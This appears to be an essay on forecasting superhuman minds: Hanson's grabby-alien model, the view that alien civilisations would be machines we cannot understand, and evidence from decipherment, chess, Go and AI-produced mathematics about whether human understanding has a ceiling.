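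Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, built a statistical model of expanding civilisations, which they call "grabby". A grabby civilisation spreads at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and keeps it until another grabby civilisation takes it. A civilisation like ours, which sees an apparently empty universe around it, cannot arise inside that space.

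The model needs only three parameters. It assumes that life has to pass several "hard steps" before it can expand, each of which would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. If there are n such steps, the chance that life has completed them all by time t rises as tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 64.

| Parameter | What it describes | How the model estimates it |
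|---|---|---|
| Power, n | How steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time | From the timing of events in Earth's history: about 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Rate constant, k | How long such civilisations take to appear | By treating our own date as typical of the dates when they begin |
| Speed, s | How fast they expand | From the absence of visible alien regions: over half the speed of light |

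On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe by volume. If our descendants also expand, they would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The estimate of speed relies on a selection effect. If a grabby civilisation starts a billion light years from here and expands at a tenth of the speed of light, its light arrives nine billion years before its colonists do, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Anyone living here has that long to see it coming. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the warning lasts only about 110 million years. If these civilisations are fast, most observers who haven't yet been overrun will see no sign of them, just as we see none.

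Hanson and colleagues also use the model to explain why humans arrived so early. Many stars will shine for far longer than the Sun, and the hard steps make late arrival more likely. The researchers calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would set a deadline, since anyone who came much later would find the universe full. The argument supports the model less if planets around small, long-lived stars can't produce advanced life, because humans may then not be very early.

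### Reading the silence

The absence of visible alien civilisations is strong evidence against civilisations that are common, conspicuous and slow to expand. It doesn't confirm that fast ones exist, because Hanson and colleagues used that absence to estimate how fast civilisations expand. The sky would look the same if no other civilisation had ever begun to expand. Similarly, Hanson noted in 1998 that nothing astronomers see is puzzling if any one star system is extremely unlikely to start a wave of colonists.

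The search has also been narrow. Hanson cited a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter was absorbing less than one per cent of each star's light. But the survey could detect only matter that re-emits this energy at temperatures near 300 kelvin, so it might have missed a much larger, colder shell.

We can't predict from selection theory alone what a colonised region would look like. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson compared the wave of colonisation to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and moves on. A wave could have passed here long ago and left the Earth untouched, surrounded by resources that were too slow to exploit. Ten years later he thought it likely that a few colonists would stay behind and make these dead regions "lively and full". In the 2021 model, a civilisation counts as grabby only if it makes visible changes. Competition at the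 frontier is compatible with either a quiet region or a transformed one, so a forecaster who expects that competition still can't say what astronomers should find.

Hanson and colleagues allow that alien regions might look only subtly different from empty space. In that case the colonists could be expanding more slowly, and astronomers might find the edges of their regions as long circular arcs across the sky. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) develops this possibility for machines. It accepts that civilisations harnessing whole galaxies are rare or absent, but argues that machines could spread without producing such a bright signature. Looking for alien objects near home, for example in images of the Moon, would then make more sense than looking only for enormous engineering projects.

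The 2021 model lowers the odds of finding quiet civilisations nearby. Suppose that grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones that last about a million years. With six hard steps, there would need to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one for us to expect that even one other had ever existed in our galaxy, and more than ten million for us to expect one to be active now. Anyone who thinks humanity has a fair chance of expanding should therefore expect our galaxy to contain no other civilisations. However, this applies only if quiet civilisations sometimes become visible, expanding ones, and it doesn't count machines that spread widely but stay hard to see.

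### Ways out of the competition

Competition can shape behaviour only if there are competitors, and Bostrom suspected in 1998 that the singularity might not leave several independent agents. Hanson also took seriously the possibility of a single ruling power. He imagined a strong, stable government that gave every colonist nearly the same personality and made each of them prevent any deviation in their neighbours, their descendants and themselves. The colonists would then expand slowly if they all wanted to.

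Hanson thought such control would be hardest to maintain once technology stopped improving. Suppose rebels leave at half the speed of light and the government sends a fleet after them a thousand years later. A fleet with better engines, travelling at 0.6 of the speed of light, catches them after 5,000 years. A fleet with the same engines never does. The government must therefore impose its rule before the first fast colonists escape, and the rule must then survive in every colony without much help from the centre. (Whether purposes can last through so many generations of machines is a separate problem.)

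Civilisations might also lose interest in expanding. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who argued that the limits of growth would leave only civilisations that had replaced material goals with spiritual ones. The futurist John Smart gave a more technological reason in 2012. According to his transcension hypothesis, advanced civilisations turn to "inner space", packing their activity into ever smaller, denser and more efficient systems, until they end in something like a black hole and we can no longer see them.

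The speed of light gives this idea some support. A signal crosses a computer ten centimetres wide in a third of a nanosecond, but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a mind that wants to think quickly should stay compact. Vinge had a similar reason for placing superintelligences on a neutron star. But a compact mind can still send probes to collect matter and energy, which it would want for many different goals, as explained earlier.

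Exceptions are the main difficulty for any theory of retreat. If 999 civilisations in a thousand turn inward and one expands, its descendants eventually fill the galaxy. The same applies within a civilisation, as the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman recognised. They thought that only peaceful societies would live long enough to colonise much of the galaxy, but specified that restraint would have to extend to every state and every individual. Smart needs to show that the pull inward is practically irresistible, and the advantages of density don't establish that.

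Finally, known physics may be incomplete. A physicist in 1900 had no good reason to rule out signals faster than light, and the limits we now accept might have exceptions just as unexpected. New theories usually keep the tested predictions of old ones, so it would be rash to expect all of the limits to be overturned. But several of these forecasts depend on one limit, the speed of light. If messages and ships could travel faster than light, a government could catch its rebels however far they had gone, frontier colonists might never become independent, and we could no longer infer from the absence of visible spheres how fast anyone was expanding.

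## The view that machines descended from alien builders would be opaque

Some astronomers who search for other civilisations expect to find machines. They think organisms on another planet built the first ones, perhaps billions of years ago, and that the machines have since built others. The lineage would have begun with creatures we know nothing about. Several of these astronomers also think we might make little sense of such machines even if we picked up their signals.

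### Why astronomers expect machines

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI (search for extraterrestrial intelligence) Institute, estimates in Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots* that a civilisation with radio will have computers within fifty years and AI fifty to a hundred years after that. The first estimate fits human history by the dates he gives in *Electronic E.T*, a Space.com article, which are around 1900 for the invention of radio and 1945 for the computer. Astronomers can't pick up a civilisation's radio signals until it has radio, so if Shostak is right, they have a couple of centuries at most to hear from the organisms before machines replace them. In another Space.com article, *Looking for E.T.?*, he calls technically competent organisms "a highly transient prey".

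The historian of astronomy Steven Dick reached the same conclusion by considering much longer periods. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), he argued that we may live in a postbiological universe, where most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. Intelligence could have appeared in our galaxy four or five billion years ago, so other civilisations may be vastly older than ours, and culture changes much faster than biology. His Intelligence Principle holds that improving knowledge and intelligence is the central force behind cultural evolution, and that any society able to increase its intelligence will do so, or fail to at its own peril. He expected a civilisation to remain biological for about a century after it entered the computer age, then to combine organisms with machines, and to consist of machines after about a thousand years.

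Dick estimated that only one civilisation in a million is biological. He got this figure by comparing a biological phase of about a thousand years with a machine phase of about a billion, and it depends heavily on the assumed length of the machine phase. If machine civilisations usually lasted only 9,000 years, one civilisation in ten would be biological. The same would be true if a tenth of all civilisations never built intelligent machines and survived as long as those that did.

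In *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015), the cosmologist Martin Rees argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, which may already be close to those limits, while computers face no such restriction. He thinks machines may overtake people within a century or two and then evolve for billions of years. Anyone who came across another civilisation would therefore be very unlikely to find it in its brief organic phase.

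All these arguments extend human history to other planets, and humans haven't yet gone through the change. In *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, a Daily Beast extract from a book by Jaime Green, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf treats a machine era as only one path life could follow. Green objects that Dick writes about cultural evolution but describes technological evolution, when a society can also progress in its arts or in how well it cares for its members. Astronomers may also be projecting the worries of their own time. Charbonneau (2024) reports in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* that scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI, in 1971, were already discussing how AI might revolutionise or destroy our world.

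Even if most civilisations consist of machines, the ones we can detect may not be typical. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, models a civilisation whose technology improves exponentially. Below a level K_min its signals are too faint for us to detect, and above a level K_max it uses methods that our instruments can't pick up. If its technology doubles every T years, we can detect it for

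τ = T · log₂(K_max / K_min)

years. Garrett assumes that K_max is a million times K_min, which amounts to about 20 doublings. A civilisation that doubles its technology every century is then detectable for 2,000 years, and one that doubles it every year for only 20. Suppose there are a hundred fast civilisations for every slow one. At any moment, astronomers could then detect about as many slow ones as fast ones, and the slow ones would use technology that resembled ours for longer.

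However, this model applies only to signals that a civilisation stops producing as it advances. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) lists exceptions, including beacons that run by themselves for thousands of years and enormous structures that outlive their builders.

### Four kinds of distance

The case for thinking that we couldn't understand such machines goes roughly as follows.

1. We interpret strangers by relying on what we share with them: bodies, needs, history and language.
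2. Organisms that evolved on another planet share few of these with us.
3. The machines they build need not keep even the organisms' needs.
4. When machines redesign themselves and their successors, each generation can move further from the original builders.
5. So we would have almost nothing to go on in interpreting the machines that exist now.

An archaeologist who digs up a stool can tell what it was for because its makers had knees and got tired, as we do. Alien builders might not have knees, and their machines wouldn't get tired. After a thousand redesigns, those machines might make objects for purposes that neither we nor the builders ever had. Machines also have more room than organisms to become strange. Ćirković (2021), in *Robot at 100*, argues that postbiological evolution can explore a much larger range of possible designs than biological evolution can.

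In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio apply this reasoning to signals. They argue that anything we detected would probably be a by-product, or even a malfunction, of some extremely complex machine rather than a message we could decode. Similarly, an engineer who recorded a refrigerator's hum could work out the frequency of the electricity supply, but not what was inside.

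A real message might be no easier to interpret. Rees and Livio point out that a radio engineer who knew only the oldest method of broadcasting would struggle to decode a modern wireless signal. A sender can also shorten a message by leaving out whatever the receiver could predict, so the most efficient messages look like noise to anyone who doesn't know how they were encoded. Machines that communicated only with one another would have no reason to include the repetition that helps outsiders decode a message.

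Rees and Livio conclude that we won't be able to understand the machines' motives, but in the same article they suggest that machine civilisations may lead quiet, contemplative lives, because natural selection will no longer shape them. That reason is doubtful, since selection could shape machines as it shapes Hanson's frontier colonists.

### Lem's unread letter

The fullest fictional example is *His Master's Voice*, a 1968 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. John W. Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write a story about a superhuman mind. Lem avoids this problem by writing about human scientists who fail to understand one.

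As Kirkus Reviews summarises the plot, the mathematician Peter Hogarth joins a secret project in Nevada to analyse a stream of neutrinos from space. He shows that it is a message from an ancient and highly advanced culture, which meant it for civilisations far beyond ours. The scientists decode one small fragment and use it to produce "Frog Eggs", a jelly that sustains itself through nuclear reactions. They never discover what the message means. Centauri Dreams' *Voice of the (SF) Master* adds that the source had been there for at least a billion years, but people could detect it only after building a suitable neutrino detector.

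Frog Eggs turn out to be useless as a weapon. New scientists arrive with original theories about the message, but according to EBSCO's summary of the novel, the number and variety of these theories make it seem less likely that anyone will ever know the truth. Hogarth still believes, without much confidence, that the senders were benevolent. The novel shows how real scientists could fail without running out of ideas, because too many explanations fit the small part of the message they can decode. It isn't evidence that they would fail, since Lem decided how the research would turn out.

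### Ideas that every mind would find

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, thought we could converse with aliens if they wanted to cooperate. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he gave two reasons for expecting them to think as we do, although he called his arguments "very weak".

Minsky's economic argument is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so any intelligence would need the idea of a thing, to manage materials and the space they fill, and the idea of a goal, to manage its time. He also argued that aliens who perceived whole scenes without dividing them into objects couldn't learn from experience. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations of features, so they would never see the same thing twice.

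Minsky's other reason, which he called sparseness, is that when relatively simple processes produce similar results, those results tend to be identical. He and his student Daniel Bobrow tested this by working through the simplest Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that follow short lists of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one symbol longer, which is in effect counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that searches among simple processes will soon find arithmetic, and that anything merely similar to arithmetic is far too complicated to find first.

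The experiment covers only very small machines, and a different way of writing the rules would have put other machines at the front of the list. Minsky's argument from arithmetic is more convincing. Suppose somebody tries to invent a number system without the number 4. If 2 plus 2 is now 5, then 5 must be even, and so must 7 and 9. Once the inventor has corrected all the other sums, the only change is that the numbers have new names.

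Both reasons apply to machines as much as to organisms. Redesign can remove a machine's interest in food, but it can't remove the need to allocate limited time and materials or produce a slightly different arithmetic. So although each generation may move further from its builders in some respects, all of them should stay similar to us in others.

Minsky conceded that his arguments might hold only for the earlier stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control over the physical world. If aliens had evolved far beyond that, we might be able to discuss only how they keep account of space and time. He also accepted that sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, which can take many forms. Introspection doesn't tell us which of our ideas are simple. For example, standing on two feet feels easy but takes elaborate machinery in the brain.

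In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal had already published Lincos, a language built on shared mathematics and designed for communicating with other civilisations. It teaches by examples. A sender might transmit two pulses, an unfamiliar signal, three pulses, another unfamiliar signal and then five pulses. After enough examples with different numbers, anyone who could count would work out that the signals mean "plus" and "equals". Freudenthal then introduced social ideas through small scenes, in which one character sets another a problem and calls the answer good or bad. A receiver might at first take "good" to mean "true" or "finished", so the sender would need more examples to rule these out. Minsky suspected that sparseness would support Freudenthal's scheme, even for social matters.

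Lincos shows that how easily we could read a message depends heavily on its sender. It is full of repetition because it is a lesson, unlike the compressed signals that machines might send one another. A superior machine could make its messages even easier to read by learning a human language. Dick expected postbiological minds to be more interested in receiving signals from organisms than in sending them, and a machine that had studied our broadcasts for a century could presumably write to us in English. We could then read its messages without solving a puzzle, although some of its ideas might still be beyond us. The anthropologist Riner (1985) also concluded in *The Contact Hypothesis* that alien cultures could sustain contact that benefited both sides.

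### Traces of the builders

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020) that some of the first superintelligent machines on other planets could have minds roughly modelled on biological brains. Her chapter *Alien Minds* calls them biologically inspired superintelligences. If so, we might understand in outline how such a machine computes, and it might keep biological goals such as survival and reproduction.

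However, the traces would be those of an alien brain, and nobody has seen one. If an engineer on Earth copies the layout of the human visual system into a robot, a scientist can recognise the borrowing by comparing the robot with a person. We couldn't compare an alien machine with its makers, so we couldn't easily tell an inherited feature from one that the machine had added later. The traces would help us most where alien brains resemble human ones, perhaps because evolution had faced the same problems on both planets. Schneider's examples of survival and reproduction are of this kind. But a machine would have reason to preserve itself whatever its final goal, as Bostrom argued, so we couldn't infer from its self-preservation that it had inherited the aim from its makers.

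Schneider doesn't expect the traces to last in every case. A self-improving machine could quickly become unrecognisable unless it chose to keep the cognitive features of the species it was modelled on, and keeping them would limit how far it could improve. Her argument therefore works best for young machines and for machines that deliberately stayed as they were.

### Two scripts from Crete

Archaeologists have long experience of interpreting messages from strangers who can't answer questions. *Archaeology, anthropology, and interstellar communication* (Vakoch, 2015), a NASA collection, connects their work with SETI. Two ancient scripts from Crete are a useful test because scholars can read only one of them.

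Between about 1400 and 1200 BC, palace clerks on Crete and the Greek mainland kept accounts on clay tablets in a script called Linear B. Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered it in 1952. He didn't know what language it recorded, though he had long suspected a relative of Etruscan. From patterns in the spelling, some of which the classicist Alice Kober had discovered, he worked out which signs shared a consonant or a vowel. He then guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns, such as Knossos and Amnisos. The names gave him sounds for some of the signs, and when he applied these to other words, he found an early form of Greek. A tablet from Pylos, on the mainland, soon supported his decipherment, because a word that his system read as "tripods" appeared next to a drawing of a three-legged cauldron.

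Linear A is an older Cretan script with many of the same signs, so scholars can guess how parts of it sounded. But nobody has convincingly connected its words with any known language, and it remains undeciphered. (The surviving texts are also few and mostly short, so the unknown language may not be the only obstacle.)

Scholars can infer the meaning of at least one word. At the end of many lists, the clerks wrote two signs that scholars pronounce *ku-ro*, followed by a number that is usually the sum of the entries above. The word almost certainly means "total". Minsky's argument would lead us to expect this, since scholars can infer the meaning from the arithmetic without knowing the language. But this hasn't enabled anyone to read the rest.

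Linear A remains undeciphered, even though the people who wrote it had human bodies and needs and lived on an island that archaeologists can visit. Ventris had more shared context when he deciphered Linear B. The script recorded Greek, which people have spoken ever since, and it included the names of towns he knew from Greek sources. This supports the view that a signal from alien machines would be very hard to read if it came without instructions for interpreting it.

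Humans wrote every script that anyone has deciphered, so the comparison doesn't show that ancestry is unimportant. Scholars relied on this throughout, expecting palace accounts to deal with things like food, livestock and workers, and recognising a drawing of a cauldron. The two scripts don't count against Lincos either, since the clerks who wrote them weren't trying to teach strangers to read.

### Reading, understanding and predicting

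How well we understand a culture doesn't depend only on whether we can read its writing. Archaeologists can't read Linear A, but they have learned a good deal about how its writers lived from their palaces, storerooms and paintings. They can read Linear B lists of offerings to the gods, but learn little from them about what the worshippers believed. Similarly, Lem's scientists decode enough of the message to make Frog Eggs without finding out why anyone would want them.

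Predicting what people will do is a separate problem. Some of the tablets from Pylos list men who were watching the coast shortly before a fire destroyed the palace. Scholars can read the lists, but they disagree about whether the palace's rulers expected an attack or posted such guards every year.

Some of the behaviour of alien machines might be easier to predict than their messages would be to read. Shostak argues that they would need energy to run on and materials to maintain or improve themselves, so he suggests looking for them near hot stars, black holes and neutron stars. He also suggests Bok globules, which are very cold clouds of dust and gas where machines could get rid of heat more efficiently. This reasoning does not depend on who built the machines. Schneider thinks it "the height of hubris" to claim that we can foresee the energy needs of a civilisation millions of years ahead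 of ours. Her objection is strong against predictions of how much energy the machines will use, but weaker against the claim that they will need some.

The culture of alien machines would be much harder to predict. Rees points out that there might not even be a society, because the whole civilisation might be a single integrated intelligence. If there were many machines, we could use the Intelligence Principle to predict that they would pass on their knowledge and keep adding to it, but not which conventions they would adopt. Dick admitted that social scientists have no widely accepted theory of how culture evolves even on Earth, and that we can't predict the cultural future of our own species. People can make reasonable guesses about human customs from historical records and familiarity with other people, but they would have neither for an alien lineage.

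## Whether human understanding has a ceiling

Vinge thought that unenhanced people would fail to understand superhuman minds even after hearing explanations. Hanson thought they would understand them, at least in outline. A schoolchild who can't follow calculus will probably follow it in a few years, whereas a dog never will. If adults facing a superhuman mind are like the child, they may learn to foresee what they can't foresee today, but if they are like the dog, they will never foresee some of it.

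### The argument from language

In 1998 Hanson questioned whether intelligence is a single ladder on which no creature can understand those more than a few rungs above it. He pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and narrow ones, which can't. A traffic light has three signals and can never report a flood, whereas English speakers can use a limited vocabulary to describe things nobody has described before. Hanson argued that a goldfish can't understand us because it can't handle abstractions at all, and that humans crossed the line from narrow to general when they acquired language. Understanding a new kind of mind might take new concepts, but he saw little reason to think people couldn't learn them. He noted how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few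 years of serious work.

Damien Sullivan made a similar point by comparing minds to computers. A machine with 4 kilobytes of memory is far weaker than one with 16 megabytes, but with enough time and storage both can run the same programs, whereas a wristwatch can't. He thought humans were on the computers' side of that divide, and had seen no evidence of another divide above it.

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He thinks human thought became universal in a single jump, as other systems have. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, but ten digits whose value depends on their position are enough to write any whole number. If he is right, a superhuman mind could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we could make up for both with technology.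 He thinks that claiming some explanations would still be beyond us is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

Numerals show that a system can become universal, but not that human thought has done so. Mathematicians can prove that ten digits are enough to write any whole number because they know exactly what a whole number is. Nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to prove anything similar about people.

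### Subjects that may be closed to us

In a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and McGinn saw no reason to think humans were free of such limits.

McGinn's example was how the brain produces consciousness. We learn about our experiences through introspection and about brain tissue through observation, but neither method gives us access to both. He concluded that neither can reveal the property connecting the two, even though that property is natural and another kind of mind might understand it.

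One objection is that a rat can't ask the questions it can't answer, whereas people have argued about the mind–body problem for centuries. Scientists also form concepts of things they can't observe, such as quarks, by reasoning from things they can. McGinn replied that reasoning from observations of the brain would only produce more physical concepts.

Even if he is right, this may matter little for prediction. Anyone can predict that a person who touches a hot stove will pull their hand away, although nobody knows how the brain produces pain. A subject that humans cannot understand would make forecasting harder only if the machines' behaviour depended on it.

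The argument from computers also has a gap, because a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the steps of any program without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for arranging the symbols. His answers are good, but he has no idea what they mean. Similarly, someone who worked through Deep Blue's calculations by hand would find its move without learning why it was good.

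### In principle and in time

Even someone who can understand anything in principle may run out of time. A person who studies ten hours a day for fifty years studies for about 180,000 hours, and a mind a million times faster could do as much thinking in eleven minutes. If an explanation took 300 years to study, nobody would live to finish it. Paper and computers extend a reader's memory, but a reader who has forgotten chapter 2 by chapter 90 may understand each page without understanding the whole argument.

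Machines can also help with this problem. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy said that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years. He thought he would probably have died without knowing the answer if he had not had its help.

Deutsch says people can use technology to overcome limits of speed and memory. If a notebook or an ordinary computer is enough, they can do this and remain as they are. If they have to enlarge their own brains, they are no longer the people Vinge was talking about. So Deutsch could be right that people can come to understand anything, even if Vinge is right that those who stay as they are won't.

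People could fall behind machines even if every explanation were easy to understand. Suppose machines publish 700 results a month and people can learn 100. After a year, people will have learned 1,200 results and have 7,200 left to learn, and at those rates the backlog will keep growing. A machine culture could be hard to follow for the same reason. An anthropologist who needs two years to learn a society's customs can't describe a society that replaces them every month, however simple the customs are.

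### Things that nobody understands alone

Hanson accepted that each person can handle only so much complexity, but denied that humanity as a whole has such a limit. Groups of people already understand things that no member understands alone. In the 1998 emails by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan gave the Boeing 747 and the spreadsheet program Excel as examples.

People cope with the complexity of an airliner by dividing the aircraft into parts. One engineer understands the wing and another the engines, and each needs only a few facts about the other's part, such as its weight and the forces it can bear. For almost any question about the aircraft, somebody at the company knows the answer, and when a part fails, investigators can usually find out why.

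Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and know a great deal about safe doses, but nobody can fully explain how the drugs remove consciousness, and hiring more doctors wouldn't change that. Doctors can still use the drugs fairly safely because they have long experience with them and the drugs don't change from one operation to the next. People would have no such experience of machines that kept redesigning themselves.

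Dividing up the work can also hide mistakes. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, and their proof runs to more than ten thousand pages. They announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one large case still had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. Few people could check the whole proof, so many mathematicians relied on it for years before it was complete.

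Firms show that people can understand very complicated things together if the parts are fairly separate. A superhuman mind's ideas might not divide this way. If an idea makes sense only to someone who can consider a thousand connected facts at once, a thousand people who each know one of those facts won't understand it.

### What players have learned from machines

Chess and Go provide some direct evidence, because programs have outplayed everyone for years and people have tried to learn from them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study with four grandmasters, describes how the researchers chose what to teach. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.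 They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked the concept could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions.

This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27 per cent of the remainder because they weren't clearly new compared with human games, which would leave 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates.

The grandmasters had all held world championship titles, and nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. If studying the solutions had no effect and each change was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about one time in eighteen.

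The study supports the claim that people can learn some of a superior player's ideas. It doesn't show what proportion they can learn, because the researchers selected concepts that looked teachable. Many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar or useless rather than too difficult. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero's extra knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The abstract of the journal version doesn't repeat this, and the paper describes the results as a proof of concept.

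People can evidently begin to use an idea before anyone can state it. One of the grandmasters improved from solving none of four puzzles on one concept to solving two, although the researchers admitted that it wasn't clear exactly what the examples had in common.

AlphaZero's chess is also partly familiar to humans. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in its network, though it was trained without human games.

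The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and strong programs soon became available to everyone. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman program to judge the quality of each decision, generating 58 billion alternative game patterns for comparison. Human decisions improved after the programs appeared, and the improvement was associated with moves that nobody had previously recorded.

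*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites earlier research suggesting that Go programs improved human play. Players with access to the programs improved significantly, while players in the Korean Army, who had no access, didn't. According to another study cited in the paper, the quality of players' decisions in Go rose by about two percentage points and levelled off in less than two years, with younger players gaining more.

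That plateau might be a ceiling, or players might have learned the easiest lessons and needed longer for the rest. Human players remain far behind machines. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, even a player rated 3,900 could expect to win only about one game in 1,600 against it.

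People may easily learn a strategy from a demonstration even when they would almost never have discovered it themselves. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,155 people collected points by moving through networks. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. Of 600 people in groups without machines, only one discovered it. Another 15 groups each had three trained machines in their first generation, and people in each later generation chose whom to copy from the one before. People in all 15 groups learned the strategy at first, and in nine they kept it through four generations without machines.

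### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers harder examples, and in them we can distinguish checking a result from understanding it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related problems. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Someone still has to do this, because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement as written.

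The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about those without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

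Some readers couldn't follow the papers at all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of the proofs simplified his research. The proof deals with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. But Vedomosti reports that Kim told the Financial Times he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) adds that the proof had not yet been verified.

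An earlier result shows that a computer-checked proof may still lack an explanation, even when it comes with a paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a reader who mastered the paper would understand a proof that the computer hadn't checked, and would still need an explanation of the one it had.

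In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof in Lean. Vedomosti described the claim as still under assessment, though 72news.ru repeated a report that researchers had verified it. Alpöge said that answers now often arrive before explanations. The mathematician Ana Caraiani called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. If she is right, mathematicians already have many of the ideas they need to understand it.

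Mathematicians' difficulty with the October papers is only weak evidence of a ceiling, because there are simpler explanations. Some of the papers are badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop", though Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that those he had looked at cited other authors better. There are also so many papers that one specialist, spending two weeks on each, would need nearly 28 years to read them all. And mathematicians had had less than two months. They took about three years to work through a human's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman posted in 2002 and 2003.

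People also have to decide how much effort to put into understanding. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. He wants to keep human understanding central, but notes that people could instead leave AI models to understand and apply the ideas. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in September that this could disrupt how mathematicians pass ideas on to one another. People could then lose an understanding they were capable of having.

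### What would settle it

To show that human understanding has a ceiling, we would need an idea that some other mind understands and people repeatedly fail to learn. A single proof that nobody can follow wouldn't be enough. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy, but nobody has found a short proof. Perhaps there isn't one, in which case a superhuman mind would have to go through a long list of cases too.

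The AlphaZero study suggests a way to look for a ceiling on human understanding. Researchers could choose a class of machine discoveries whose results people can verify, and show that studying examples helps other machines solve new problems of the same kind. They could then teach the examples to people, with good teachers, machine tutors and years of practice. If group after group could confirm every result but never got better at new problems, the class would be a serious candidate for being beyond human understanding.

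A further experiment could help decide between Deutsch and McGinn. The researchers would limit the machine students to roughly a human's memory and to the number of examples a person could study in a lifetime. If the machines then failed too, the obstacle would probably be memory or time, as Deutsch would expect. If they still succeeded, people would seem to lack some way of forming the concept, as McGinn's view allows.

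Brinkmann and colleagues suggest AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a possible case. Scientists can check its predictions against laboratory measurements, but Brinkmann and colleagues say its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. For now, they classify it as an unlearnable discovery.

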